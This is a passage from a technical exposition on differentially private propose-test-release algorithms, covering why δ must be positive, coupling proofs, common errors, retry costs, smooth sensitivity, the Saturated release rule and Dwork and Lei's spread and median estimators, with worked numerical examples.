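The harm from such a release depends on how far the local sensitivity exceeds β. If dataset B passes by mistake, the algorithm publishes its median of 0 with noise of scale 100, while on dataset C it would publish 1000 with the same noise. A negative output is then e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely on B as on C, so someone who sees one and knows the other six incomes would be almost certain of the seventh. The release has an effective ε of 10 instead of 1. If the local sensitivity had been 120, the effective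 ε would have been 1.2, only slightly worse than planned. An exact release has no such milder case, because it publishes the true answer without noise.

Even so, a wrongly passed test discloses one answer with too little protection, which is milder than the worst failures the definition allows, such as publishing every record with probability δ.

People whose records are in a safe dataset do not run this risk. If x is safe, every neighbour of x has an answer within β of f(x), so the proof gives a factor of e^(2ε) with no δ. But the office cannot promise this stronger guarantee in advance, because the algorithm must also keep private whether the data are safe.

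### Why δ cannot be zero

The threshold T grows without limit as δ approaches 0, which suggests a problem. Using a different kind of noise doesn't solve it, for a reason unrelated to the Laplace distribution. This is true even of noise that never exceeds 13, which would prevent an unsafe dataset from ever passing a threshold of 13.12.

*Approximate Differential Privacy* (Wu, 2021) explains that when δ = 0, an outcome that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on all its neighbours. So if the algorithm never answers on an unsafe dataset, it can never answer on that dataset's neighbours, or on their neighbours, and so on. Any dataset is at most n replacements from any other, so the algorithm never answers at all.

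The alternative is to let unsafe datasets pass with some small positive probability. But a negative output would still be 22,000 times as likely on one of datasets B and C as on the other. Making both probabilities tiny does not help, because pure differential privacy compares them only by their ratio. With δ = 0, the algorithm would need an ε of at least 10 for this pair, and no finite ε would be enough for an exact release.

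Wu questions whether such a strict rule is necessary. If an outcome has probability 10⁻⁸⁰ on one dataset and 0 on its neighbour, seeing it would reveal which dataset the algorithm used, but nobody will ever see it. A positive δ lets propose-test-release ignore such events, although in practice an office sets δ far above 10⁻⁸⁰.

### A proof by coupling

Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues (2016), in *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy*, prove the guarantee for exact release in a different way. They wanted proofs that a computer could check, partly because several published versions of the sparse vector technique, a method for answering many queries, had incorrect privacy proofs. Propose-test-release was a useful example because its privacy depends on accuracy. The algorithm protects people as long as the noisy distance is close enough to the true one.

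A coupling imagines two runs of an algorithm side by side, one on x and one on its neighbour y, and links their random draws. An approximate coupling permits links that do not quite match the real probabilities, and keeps account of the cost. Formally, let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distributions of the two outputs. A relation Ψ between outputs holds at cost (ε, δ) if there are two distributions over pairs, μ_L and μ_R, with these properties:

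- Both give probability only to pairs that satisfy Ψ.
- The first member of a pair drawn from μ_L has distribution μ₁, and the second member of a pair drawn from μ_R has distribution μ₂.
- For every set E of pairs, μ_L(E) ≤ e^ε · μ_R(E) + δ.

If Ψ is "the two outputs are equal", this amounts to the inequality in the definition of differential privacy. One can therefore prove that an algorithm is private by linking the two runs step by step until their outputs agree, and adding up the privacy loss at each step.

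Barthe and colleagues combine this with "up-to-bad" reasoning, a technique from cryptography. They show that the outputs agree unless some bad event happens, bound the probability of that event separately, and add it to δ. If the event concerns the run on y rather than the run on x, their rule first multiplies the probability by e^ε.

Their version of the algorithm counts the changes needed to reach a dataset with a different answer. This count, c(x), is one more than the distance to instability, so they also add one to the threshold, which becomes ln(1/δ)/ε + 1. The proof then goes as follows:

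1. Call it a bad event if the noise in the run on x is ln(1/δ)/ε or more in absolute value. The Laplace tail bound limits the probability of this to δ.
2. Link the two noisy counts so that they are equal. The true counts differ by at most one, so this costs ε.
3. Both runs now make the same decision. If they abstain, both return ⊥.
4. If they answer, the noisy count is above ln(1/δ)/ε + 1. Without the bad event, the noise accounts for less than ln(1/δ)/ε of this, so c(x) is greater than 1. One change cannot then alter the answer, and f(x) = f(y).

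The outputs agree unless the bad event happens, so the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

Barthe and colleagues only sketch this proof. They describe making the noise the same in both runs, but the second step has to make the noisy counts the same. With equal noise added to both, true counts of 15 and 14 could still land on opposite sides of the threshold, and one run would answer while the other abstained.

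The sketch also counts very negative noise as a bad event, although such noise can only make the algorithm abstain. Counting only large positive noise would halve the probability and permit the lower threshold ln(1/(2δ))/ε + 1. The proof by cases gives the same result, but it requires comparing the probabilities of outputs. The coupling proof requires only one tail bound and some reasoning about which branch the program takes, so it suits a proof checker better. Barthe and colleagues built their rules into EasyCrypt, a tool for computer-checked proofs, and used it to verify a more complicated algorithm, a variant of sparse vector that reports which queries have answers between two limits.

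### Common errors

If an office abstains and publishes its exact score to explain why, it reveals the information that the noise was meant to hide. In the two-option election from the previous section, a vote of 81 to 20 has a score of 30, and a vote of 80 to 21 has a score of 29. Anyone who knows the other 100 votes can work out the last one from the score.

The noisy score is safe to publish, and publishing it adds no privacy loss beyond the ε already counted for the test. When two neighbouring datasets have answers more than β apart, both true scores are 0, so their noisy scores have the same distribution. An office that wants to show how close it came to passing the test can therefore report D(x) + Z, as long as it does not also disclose Z.

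Choosing β by looking at the data is a subtler mistake. Suppose an office with 101 incomes between 0 and 1000 picks the smallest β that gives a score of at least 20, so that it will almost certainly pass the test. It then runs the algorithm as usual, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Consider two neighbouring datasets in which everyone earns either 0 or 1000:

| | 71 people earn 0 | 70 people earn 0 |
|---|---|---|
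| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Score with β = 0 | 20 | 19 |
| Smallest β with a score of at least 20 | 0 | 1000 |
| Noise scale | 0 | 1000 |
| Chance of publishing exactly 0 | 99.95% | 0 |

On the second dataset, every β below 1000 has a score of 19, so the office has to raise β to the global sensitivity. The published number then reveals which of the two datasets the office holds. The same leak occurs when the office scales the noise to the local sensitivity. The test does not prevent it, because the proof relies on β being the same for x and y.

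Dwork and Lei allow two sources for the proposal. It can be a default, based on what robust statistics predicts for well-behaved data and on the public number of records. It can also come from an earlier differentially private calculation, such as a noisy estimate of the data's spread. The office must then add the privacy loss from that calculation to the total. Redberg and colleagues point out that a β that is too small gives ⊥ and one that is too large adds needless noise, but each attempt to find a value in between uses more of the privacy budget.

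The remaining error is to use a score that can jump, like the election score that dropped from 30 to 0 when the winner fell below 80% of the vote. The proof then fails at the inequality p(x) ≤ e^ε · p(y), which requires neighbours' scores to differ by at most one. If they can differ by at most a known number s, the office can repair the test by multiplying both the noise scale and the threshold by s. With s = 2, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise has scale 2 and the threshold is 26.24. This doesn't help when s is nearly as large as the scores.

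The software can also make the score jump. Suppose a program searches for the nearest unsafe dataset and reports a score of 0 if it has not finished within an hour. The running time depends on the data, so changing one record might push the search past the limit and turn a score of 40 into 0. Limiting the search distance is safer than limiting the time. If the program always searches up to 50 changes away and reports 50 when it finds nothing closer, the score is the smaller of D(x) and 50, which still changes by at most one between neighbours.

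## What abstaining costs and how to abstain less

Dwork and Lei saw little harm in an algorithm that sometimes declines to answer. They argue that if one record can change a statistic a lot, the statistic may describe the data poorly, and there is "no point in insisting on an outcome". This applies to dataset B, where people earn either nothing or the maximum. But the algorithm can also decline when the statistic describes the data well. The median of the 101 integers from 450 to 550 does so and has a local sensitivity of only 1, yet an office that proposes β = 10 gets no answer about 98 times in 100, because with so few records, a small β leaves the score below the threshold.

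### The score that makes an answer likely

Let p be the largest chance of abstaining that the office will accept. The algorithm abstains when D(x) + Z is at most T. If the score is above the threshold, this happens only when Z is −(D(x) − T) or lower, which has probability e^(−ε(D(x) − T))/2. Requiring this to be at most p gives

D(x) ≥ T + ln(1/(2p))/ε.

The distance this dataset needs is the sum of two terms. The first, T = ln(1/(2δ))/ε, keeps unsafe datasets from passing, except with probability δ. The second, ln(1/(2p))/ε, keeps this dataset from failing, except with probability p. Their sum is ln(1/(4δp))/ε.

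With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and p = 1%, the requirement is 13.12 + 3.91 = 17.03, so a whole-number score must be at least 18. Cutting p to 0.1% raises the minimum to 20. With ε = 0.1 and p = 1%, the score must be at least 171. The median of 101 values can't meet that requirement for any β below the full width of the scale, because changing all 101 records is always enough to produce an unsafe dataset, so the score can't exceed 101.

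Below the threshold, the chance of an answer is δ·e^(εD(x)). It starts at δ for an unsafe dataset and grows by a factor of e^ε with each record. For the 101 values, with ε = 1 for the test and ε = 1 for the release, the proposals from before work out as follows:

| Proposed bound β | Stability score | Chance of an answer | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.2% | 10 |
| 14 | 14 | 79% | 14 |
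| 18 | 18 | 99.6% | 18 |
| 20 | 20 | 99.95% | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | all but 1 in 43 million | 30 |

The whole procedure has ε = 2. The plain Laplace mechanism with the same ε would add noise of scale 500, so even β = 30 gives a much more accurate answer.

### What a failed test costs

The office can publish ⊥ safely, because it calculates the result of the test from the noisy score alone. A reader who sees ⊥ still learns something about one person's record, though no more than the factor of e that ε = 1 permits. With β = 14, the 101 values have a score of 14 and the algorithm abstains 21% of the time. On a neighbouring dataset with a score of 13, it abstains 56% of the time. Dwork and Lei's statement that "no information is leaked by the decision itself" is therefore too strong if taken literally.

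This is why a failed test still uses its share of the privacy budget. The office has used ε without getting a median. It can still use the other ε, which it had reserved for the noise in the answer, for something else.

A ⊥ can also mislead readers who take it for a finding. In variable selection, for example, an algorithm might return an empty list because no variable seems to matter, or ⊥ because the list was not stable enough to release. Gu and Cai distinguish these results and suggest that investigators who get ⊥ collect more data before trying again. More data can make the list more accurate as well as more stable, while raising ε only makes the same list easier to release.

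### Choosing the proposed bound

A larger β adds more noise but makes an answer more likely. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (2023) likewise splits the accuracy analysis of its algorithm into the scale of the noise and the probability that the proposed bound is too small. The noise scale is easy to analyze because it is proportional to the bound, but it is harder to show that typical data will pass the test.

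Near the threshold, a slightly larger β is worth the extra noise. Raising β from 14 to 20 makes the noise 43% larger but cuts the chance of abstaining from 21% to 0.05%. Raising it from 20 to 30 makes the noise another 50% larger with almost no benefit, because the office was already nearly certain to get an answer. A sensible β for these data is therefore around 18 to 20.

That is much larger than the local sensitivity of 1. Suppose the values near the median are evenly spaced, a distance g apart. The score is then about β/g, so the office needs

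β ≈ g · ln(1/(4δp))/ε,

or about 17g for ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and p = 1%. Propose-test-release does not let the office add noise at the level of the local sensitivity. It lets the office add noise at a level some way above it, by a factor that depends only on ε, δ and p. As the dataset grows, g shrinks, and β can shrink with it. If there were 1,001 values between 450 and 550, each 0.1 from the next, β = 1.8 would give the same score of 18 that β = 18 gives for 101 values.

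The formula also shows how to split the budget. If the test uses ε₁ and the release uses ε₂, the noise scale is β/ε₂, or about g · ln(1/(4δp))/(ε₁ε₂). For a fixed total, the product ε₁ε₂ is largest, and the noise smallest, when the two are equal, so an even split is best for evenly spaced data, apart from rounding.

The office must choose β without looking at the data, so it needs some other idea of how densely the values lie. Statistical theory can supply one. *Differentially private sub-Gaussian location estimators* (2019) sets the proposed bound for a median at a constant times

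(ln n/(εn)) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(8/α) + ε),

where α is the allowed probability that the accuracy guarantee fails. This has the same structure as the calculation above, with one logarithm for δ and one for the risk of a bad result. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/n because a larger sample packs more values around the median. The main technical difficulty in the proof is to show that the stability score of a random sample is large enough with high probability.

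If the data do not follow the assumed pattern, privacy still holds, but the office's proposed bound may be far too small. To get an answer, the office can try again, fall back on larger noise, or use smooth sensitivity from the start.

### Trying again with a larger bound

Suppose the office proposes β = 10, gets ⊥, and tries again with β = 20. Dwork and Lei call this a cascade and show that it uses 3ε of the privacy budget in total, compared with 4ε under basic composition, which counts 2ε for each attempt. An answer from the second attempt requires a failed test, a passed test and a noisy release, and changing one record changes the probability of each by at most a factor of e^ε. The first attempt adds only ε because it stopped before the release step.

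In general, k attempts use (k + 1)ε and kδ of the privacy budget. *Privacy accounting εconomics* (2022) uses the same saving, where every failed attempt uses ε and only the last uses 2ε.

After a failed test, the office can also use the noisy score to choose its next proposal, and using the score causes no further privacy loss. A noisy score of 9.3 with β = 10 would suggest making the next proposal about twice as large. If the noisy score is close to zero, a much bigger increase may be necessary.

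Allowing for a retry still adds a lot of noise when the total budget is fixed, even if the office never uses it. To allow for two attempts within ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the office has to run each step with ε = 2/3 and each test with δ = 5 × 10⁻⁷. For a 99% chance of passing, the score must now be at least 27, so the 101 values need β = 27. Dividing β by 2/3 gives noise of scale 40.5, more than double the scale of 18 for a single attempt with β = 18.

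A longer search can add more noise than the plain Laplace mechanism. An office with no idea of the spread might try 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then 1000, which is the global sensitivity and always passes. That is 11 attempts, so each step gets ε = 1/6. If the office also divides δ by 11, the threshold rises to 93. The score of the 101 values is at most 50 for bounds below 500, and 63 for β = 512. More than 99% of the time, the office therefore reaches 1000 and publishes the median with noise of scale 6000, compared with 500 for the plain Laplace mechanism.

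*Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) says the biggest challenge in applying propose-test-release is knowing which bound to propose. It uses private tuning methods to choose among many proposals without adding up a separate privacy loss for each one.

### Falling back on worst-case noise

The algorithm can publish the answer with noise based on the global sensitivity instead of returning ⊥. Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues use a fallback of this kind. The algorithm then always returns an answer, and the test affects only how accurate that answer is.

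If the fallback after a failed test adds Laplace noise of scale GS/ε, the algorithm keeps its (2ε, δ) guarantee. When two neighbouring datasets have answers within β of each other, the test result contributes a factor of at most e^ε, and the noise contributes at most another e^ε, whichever scale is used. When their answers are more than β apart, both datasets pass with the same probability δ, and after a failure the larger noise hides the difference to within a factor of e^ε. The office can also announce which scale it used, because this argument treats passing and failing separately. It should, because otherwise readers cannot tell a precise median from a nearly worthless one.

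For the 101 values, the fallback noise has scale 1000, twice that of the plain Laplace mechanism, because half the budget has gone on the test. The average size of Laplace noise equals its scale, which gives a simple way to compare proposals:

| Proposed bound β | Chance of the fallback | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | 978 |
| 14 | 21% | 219 |
| 19 | 0.14% | 20.4 |
| 20 | 0.05% | 20.5 |
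| 30 | 1 in 43 million | 30 |

An office that proposes 10 would do better to skip the test and accept an average error of 500. The best whole-number proposal is 19. However, the average counts a useless answer as an error of 1000, and an office that would rather publish nothing than a number with that much noise should keep ⊥.

### Smooth sensitivity

Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim and colleagues developed before propose-test-release, avoids the test altogether. With LSₖ(x) still standing for the largest local sensitivity that k changes to x can produce, the noise depends on

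S(x) = max e^(−sk) · LSₖ(x), over k = 0, 1, 2, ...

Setting k = 0 shows that S(x) is at least the local sensitivity of x.

For neighbours x and y, S(x) is at most e^s · S(y). Any dataset within k changes of x is within k + 1 changes of y, so LSₖ(x) ≤ LSₖ₊₁(y). Multiplying both sides by e^(−sk) gives

e^(−sk) · LSₖ(x) ≤ e^s · e^(−s(k+1)) · LSₖ₊₁(y) ≤ e^s · S(y)

for every k, including the one at which the left-hand side is largest.

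The office then publishes f(x) plus Laplace noise of scale 2S(x)/ε, with s = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)). *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) uses this (ε, δ) version for medians. The factor of 2 divides the budget between two differences:

- The answers on x and y differ by at most LS(x), which is at most S(x). Dividing by the noise scale gives ε/2.
- The noise scales differ by a factor of at most e^s. This changes the probability density by a factor of roughly e^(st) at a point t noise scales from the centre. The exponent st stays below ε/2 until t reaches ln(2/δ), and the noise goes that far with probability only δ/2.

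The second difference explains why this version needs a positive δ, because even a small change of scale produces a large ratio in the far tails. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes smooth sensitivity as still the primary approach for adapting noise to the data under pure differential privacy. The noise must then come from a distribution with heavier tails, which makes very large errors more common.

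For the 101 values, with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, s is about 0.069. While k is below 50, the local sensitivity after k changes is k + 1, and its weighted value never exceeds 5.7. At k = 50, all 50 values above the median can be moved to 1000, the end of the scale. This creates a gap of 500, which has a weight of 0.032. The smooth sensitivity is therefore 15.9, and with ε = 2 the noise scale is also 15.9.

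Smooth sensitivity works better on this dataset. For the same ε and δ, it adds less noise than propose-test-release with β = 18 or 20, and it always gives an answer. It also doesn't require the office to guess β.

This result depends on incomes being capped at 1000, though. Once the cap exceeds about 1,130, propose-test-release adds less noise than smooth sensitivity. With a cap of 1,000,000, the noise scale for smooth sensitivity would be about 32,000, while propose-test-release with β = 20 would still add noise of scale 20. If incomes have no upper limit, the smooth sensitivity is infinite.

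Dwork and Lei's objection about outliers applies here even though the data contain none, because the maximum also covers datasets in which half the values have moved to the end of the scale.

The objection weakens as the dataset grows. With 1,001 values spaced 0.1 apart, 500 values must change before the end of the scale enters the calculation, and the weight at that distance is about 10⁻¹⁵, so a maximum income of 1,000,000 makes no difference. The noise scale is 0.57, whereas propose-test-release needs β = 1.8, and therefore a noise scale of 1.8, to have a 99.6% chance of answering. For a one-dimensional median, propose-test-release has the advantage mainly when the dataset is small and the range is very large or unlimited.

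Propose-test-release can have a clearer advantage for other statistics. Smooth sensitivity requires a bound on the local sensitivity at every distance from the data, whereas testing one proposed bound requires only the distance at which that bound fails. When smooth sensitivity is too hard to compute exactly, an office may use any larger function that also changes by at most a factor of e^s between neighbours, as *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) explains, but a loose one brings back the excess noise. *Advancing Differential Privacy* also lists poor performance in many dimensions among the limitations of smooth sensitivity.

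*Differentially Private and Scalable Estimation of the Network Principal Component* (2025) uses propose-test-release to publish the leading eigenvector of a network's adjacency matrix, a list of numbers that summarises which nodes are most strongly connected. The paper chose this approach because an existing smooth-sensitivity method gave no tangible improvement over noise based on the global sensitivity. It uses a conservative lower bound in place of the exact distance.

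Bun and Steinke (2019) also improved smooth sensitivity, designing three new noise distributions for it in *Average-Case Averages*. These distributions satisfy concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the definition that limits the privacy loss on average instead of at every output. Bun and Steinke used them to estimate a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, and found that they compared favourably with earlier distributions.

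### The best release rule for exact answers

All of these options keep the same test, which adds Laplace noise to a stability score and compares the result with a threshold. There are other ways to turn the score into a decision. *Differentially private projection-depth-based medians* (2023) describes any test by the probability with which each dataset passes, and proves that the complete algorithm can be (ε, δ)-differentially private only if the test is too. This raises the question of how high these probabilities can be while the test remains private.

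Gu and Cai answered this question for exact releases in 2026. Let q(k) be the probability of releasing the answer when the score is k, and suppose q(k) never decreases as k increases. Differential privacy limits q in three ways.

The first applies to unsafe datasets. If a dataset x and a neighbour have different answers, both score 0. The mechanism releases x's answer with probability q(0) when run on x and probability 0 when run on the neighbour, so q(0) can be at most δ.

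The other two apply to neighbours with scores k and k + 1. Their answers are the same, so only the probabilities of release and abstention can differ. Applying the definition of differential privacy to a release gives

q(k + 1) ≤ e^ε · q(k) + δ.

Applying it to an abstention gives 1 − q(k) ≤ e^ε · (1 − q(k + 1)) + δ, which rearranges to

q(k + 1) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − q(k) − δ).

Gu and Cai's rule, which they call Saturated PTR, goes right up to these limits. It starts from q(0) = δ and sets

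q(k + 1) = min{ 1, e^ε · q(k) + δ, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − q(k) − δ) }.

No other rule of this kind can release more often at any score. Suppose a rule u obeys the limits and u(k) ≤ q(k), which is true for k = 0. The limits on u(k + 1) tighten as u(k) falls, so they are no looser than the limits on q(k + 1). Since q(k + 1) is the largest value its limits allow, u(k + 1) ≤ q(k + 1), and by induction the inequality holds at every score.

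To use the rule, the office computes the score, looks up q and releases the answer with that probability. If the score is not a whole number, it rounds up first. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two rules compare as follows:

| Stability score | Laplace test | Saturated rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 13 | 44% | 70% |
| 14 | 79% | 89% |
| 20 | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| 27 | 99.99995% | 100% |

The improvement comes from the δ in the limits. Below its threshold, the Laplace test multiplies the chance of release by e^ε for each additional record and never uses the δ that the definition allows on top. The Saturated rule adds δ at every step, and later steps multiply what earlier steps added. While release is still unlikely, this gives

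q(k) = δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + ... + e^(kε)),

where the Laplace test has only the last term. With ε = 1 the last term dominates, and the sum is about 1.6 times as large. The office gains the equivalent of roughly half a record.

The gain is much greater when ε is small, because the terms in the sum are closer in size. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the sum is about 10 times its last term. At a score of 108, the Laplace test releases the answer 4.9% of the time and the Saturated rule 52% of the time. Releasing with 99% probability requires a score of 171 under the Laplace test and 147 under the Saturated rule. This difference could determine whether a small vote or survey yields a result.

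### When release becomes certain

The Laplace test can always fail, however high the score, because the noise has no lower limit. Under the Saturated rule, release becomes certain at a finite score. Gu and Cai prove that this score is at most

(4/ε) · ln(ε/δ),

provided that 0 < ε ≤ 1 and 0 < δ ≤ ε/16. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 55, while running the recurrence shows that release is certain from a score of 27. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 460 and the actual score is 217.

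The bound is about twice the true value in both cases, and the form of the rule suggests why. The probability of releasing an answer takes roughly ln(ε/(2δ))/ε steps to rise from δ to one half. The probability of abstaining then follows the same recurrence in reverse, falling from one half to zero in about as many steps. The total is close to (2/ε) · ln(ε/(2δ)), or 26 and 216 steps for these two examples.

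Being certain not to abstain matters most in theorems about large problems. To identify the relevant variables among d candidates, a method may have to keep its failure probability below d^(−c) for some constant c. By the formula at the start of this section, the Laplace test then needs a score about c · ln(d)/ε above its threshold. The Saturated rule doesn't need this extra margin, because it never abstains above a score that depends only on ε and δ. In practice the difference is often negligible. For example, at a score of 27 with ε = 1, the Laplace test abstains about once in two million runs.

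Gu and Cai trace the recurrence to work by Awan and Slavković in 2018 on private tests for yes-or-no data, and by Desfontaines and colleagues in 2022 on partition selection. In partition selection, an office publishes a table of counts by category but must hide any category that might exist only because of one person. A category with one member can appear with probability at most δ, and the probability can rise with each further member. The same limits apply because a count of members, like a stability score, changes by at most one between neighbouring datasets.

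Two other release rules appeared in 2026, both based on the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. According to Gu and Cai, the probability of release under Logistic PTR, from a paper by Shen, Tong and Wang on private estimation, never reaches 1, so the rule needs the same extra margin as the Laplace test. A logistic curve protects privacy if each additional record multiplies the odds of release by e^ε, because the probabilities of release and of abstention then each change by less than a factor of e^ε. But such a curve uses none of the extra δ. If its release probability starts at δ = 10⁻⁶ with ε = 1, it gives a 55% chance of release at a score of 14, compared with 79% for the Laplace test.

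*NetPTR* (Wang and Shen, 2026) applies propose-test-release to finding communities in a network, such as groups of friends. The algorithm tests the stability of coordinates that place each node near others in its community, then releases the coordinates with noise. For ordinary networks, the paper defines neighbouring datasets as differing in one connection rather than a person's whole record. Gu and Cai describe the release rule as a truncated logistic curve. The release probability reaches 1 at a finite score, as it does under the Saturated rule, but does not follow the optimal recurrence before that.

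The Saturated rule also works for answers that need noise, although Gu and Cai state it only for exact ones. Suppose two neighbouring datasets have scores k and k + 1 and answers that differ by at most β. Moving between them multiplies the probability of any set of published numbers by at most e^(2ε) and adds at most δ. The probability of ⊥ can also require an extra δ, but only when moving in the direction that lowers the chance of release, so the two additions never occur together. If the answers differ by more than β, both scores are 0 and both datasets pass with probability δ, as in the original proof. The guarantee is still (2ε, δ). For the 101 values with β = 14, the office could raise its chance of publishing the median from 79% to 89% without more noise or a larger privacy budget.

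In exchange, the office would give up the Laplace test's noisy score, which it could otherwise publish after a failure or use to choose its next proposal. The Saturated rule produces only a decision, so an office that expects to need several attempts may still prefer the Laplace test.

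## The first algorithms, for spread, median and regression

An office has to choose its proposed bound without looking at the data. For a median, the right choice depends on how closely the values are packed, and the office may not know whether they spread over hundreds or millions. Dwork and Lei's 2009 algorithms therefore first estimate the spread under differential privacy, then use that estimate to set the bounds for medians and regressions.

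### Why robust statistics was the starting point

Statisticians were measuring how far one observation can move an estimate long before differential privacy existed. Their main tool is the influence function, which is defined by mixing a small fraction t of records, all with the value x, into a distribution. The influence of x is the resulting change in the estimate divided by t, as t goes to zero. Robust estimators usually have a bounded influence function, however extreme x is.

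The full 2008 version of Dwork and Lei's paper uses a form of this for actual datasets: add one record x to n existing ones, and multiply the change in the estimate by n + 1. For the mean, the result is x minus the old mean, which has no limit. For the median, it depends on the distribution of the data:

- If the density at the median is positive, the result stays bounded as n grows, with high probability. One record then moves the median by an amount of order 1/n.
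- If the density there is zero, the result can grow in proportion to n. When half the incomes are near 20 and half near 80, one record can move the median across the gap, no matter how many people there are.

A robust estimator therefore tends to have low local sensitivity on well-behaved data, and the theory predicts how low, so the office can propose a realistic bound.

Avella-Medina (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Parametric Inference*, later showed that estimators with bounded influence can readily be made private by adding noise, but that some private estimators do not have bounded influence in the limit. In this sense, differential privacy is a weaker requirement than bounded influence.

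### The interquartile range

Dwork and Lei measure spread by the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the value a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the value three quarters of the way up. An office that knows nothing about the scale of its data cannot sensibly propose a bound in dollars. It can propose a ratio, however, so the algorithm works with the logarithm

H(D) = ln(IQR(D)) / ln(1 + 1/ln n),

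which is the logarithm of the IQR to base 1 + 1/ln n. The proposed bound on the local sensitivity of H is always 1. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Divide the number line into bins of width 1, with edges at the whole numbers, and find the bin that contains H(D).
2. Count the records that must change before H leaves this bin. Call the count A(D).
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to A(D). If the result is at most ln²n + 1, this attempt returns ⊥.
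4. Otherwise, draw z from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε and return IQR(D) · (1 + 1/ln n)^z.
5. If the attempt returned ⊥, repeat it once with every bin shifted by half.

As with the binned median, A(D) − 1 is a valid stability score, which is why the threshold has an extra 1. The count changes by at most one between neighbours. If their values of H lie in different bins, both counts are 1, and if they lie in the same bin, the usual argument for distances applies.

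Suppose 10,000 people have incomes with an IQR of $30,000, and the office measures incomes in thousands of dollars. The base is 1.109, so each bin's upper edge is about 11% above its lower edge. H(D) is 32.998, just below the edge at 33, which an IQR less than $10 larger would reach. If about 150 incomes fall in each $1,000 near the quartiles, one or two changes are enough to cross the edge. This is far below the threshold of 85.8, so the first attempt almost certainly fails.

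The bins cause this problem, because the IQR of these data is very stable. In the shifted set, H(D) lies in the bin from 32.5 to 33.5, which corresponds to an IQR of about $28,500 to $31,600. Moving H(D) out of that bin takes more than 200 changes to the data, so the second attempt succeeds. Every value is at least a quarter of a bin from the nearest edge in one of the two sets.

The noise multiplies the IQR by a random factor. With ε = 1, the released value is within a factor of 1.36 of the true IQR 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 22.

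### What the threshold guarantees

The algorithm is (3ε, n^(−ε ln n))-differentially private. A dataset with A(D) = 1 passes a test only if the noise exceeds ln²n, which has probability

e^(−ε ln²n)/2 = n^(−ε ln n)/2.

Two attempts give twice this, which is the δ in the guarantee.

Dwork and Lei call this δ negligible because it eventually falls faster than any fixed power of 1/n. But for a given dataset it depends heavily on ε:

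| Number of records | ε per step | δ | 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | about 10⁻³⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 127,000 | 0.1 | about 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the first row, δ is far smaller than necessary because the threshold is higher than it needs to be. In the second row, δ is larger than 1/n, which is too large for a meaningful guarantee. Both problems arise because the threshold doesn't depend on ε. An office can instead fix δ and set the threshold to 1 + ln(1/δ)/ε. For δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 14.8 when ε = 1 and 139 when ε = 0.1.

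The accuracy theorem assumes that the records are drawn independently from one distribution, whose cumulative distribution function has a positive derivative at both quartiles. It assumes nothing about the tails or the range. Under these assumptions, the algorithm outputs ⊥ with probability of order n^(−ε ln n), and the released value converges to the distribution's IQR as n grows.

The convergence is slow because the noise factor shrinks only as 1/ln n. Narrowing the bins from 11% to 5% would take about 485 million records. Dwork and Lei chose the base so that a bin would be much wider than the random variation of a sample, which is of order 1/√n. They say that much narrower bins would also work, but they mainly want a rough figure to use in other algorithms. An office that needs a better IQR can use the rough one to set bins for each quartile, then release the two quartiles with additive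 noise.

The rough estimate also gives a private trimmed mean, which averages the values left after discarding a fixed share at each end. Replacing one record moves this average by at most the distance between the two cut-off points, divided by roughly the number of values kept. The office estimates that distance with the same algorithm, multiplies the estimate by a small power of n in case it is too low, and scales the noise to the result.

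### The median

The median algorithm takes the estimated spread s and sets the width of its bins to

h = s · n^(−1/3).

The median algorithm then runs the same noisy test on the number of changes needed to move the median out of its bin, with a threshold of ln²n + 1 in the 2008 version and ln²n + 2 in the published one. If the test passes, it releases the median with Laplace noise of scale h/ε. If not, it tries again with the bins shifted by half a bin width. If the spread algorithm returned ⊥, the median algorithm does too.

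The width h is the proposed bound. The whole procedure, including the estimate of the spread, is (6ε, δ)-differentially private with a negligible δ. Its accuracy theorem requires the assumptions for the IQR and a positive density at the median. Under these assumptions, the algorithm converges to the true median, even if incomes have no upper limit and the office knows nothing in advance about where the median lies.

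For the 10,000 incomes, an estimated spread of $30,000 gives h = $1,392. Suppose 180 incomes fall in each $1,000 near the median, about what a bell curve with this IQR would give. The sampling error of the median then has a standard deviation of about $280, and the noise with ε = 1 is much larger. More data would make the noise even larger relative to the sampling error, because the noise falls as n^(−1/3) and the sampling error as n^(−1/2). Avella-Medina criticises these algorithms for their slow convergence. Dwork and Lei also allow narrower bins, of width s · n^(−1/2+γ) for a small positive γ, which make the noise fall almost as fast as the sampling error.

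At this size, the high threshold can also prevent the algorithm from giving an answer. In the worst case, the median lies a quarter of a bin from the nearest edge in both sets, with only about 63 incomes in between. The noisy count must exceed 85.8, so both attempts almost always fail. By the same calculation, the algorithm returns ⊥ for about a third of the median's possible positions within its bin. With 100,000 people from the same distribution, a quarter of a bin holds about 290 incomes and the threshold is about 134, so the problem disappears. It also disappears with 10,000 people if the office fixes δ at 10⁻⁶ and uses the threshold of 14.8.

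### Regression through many small fits

In linear regression, each record has an outcome y and a list x of p explanatory values, and the model is

y = x₁θ₁ + ... + x_pθ_p + error.

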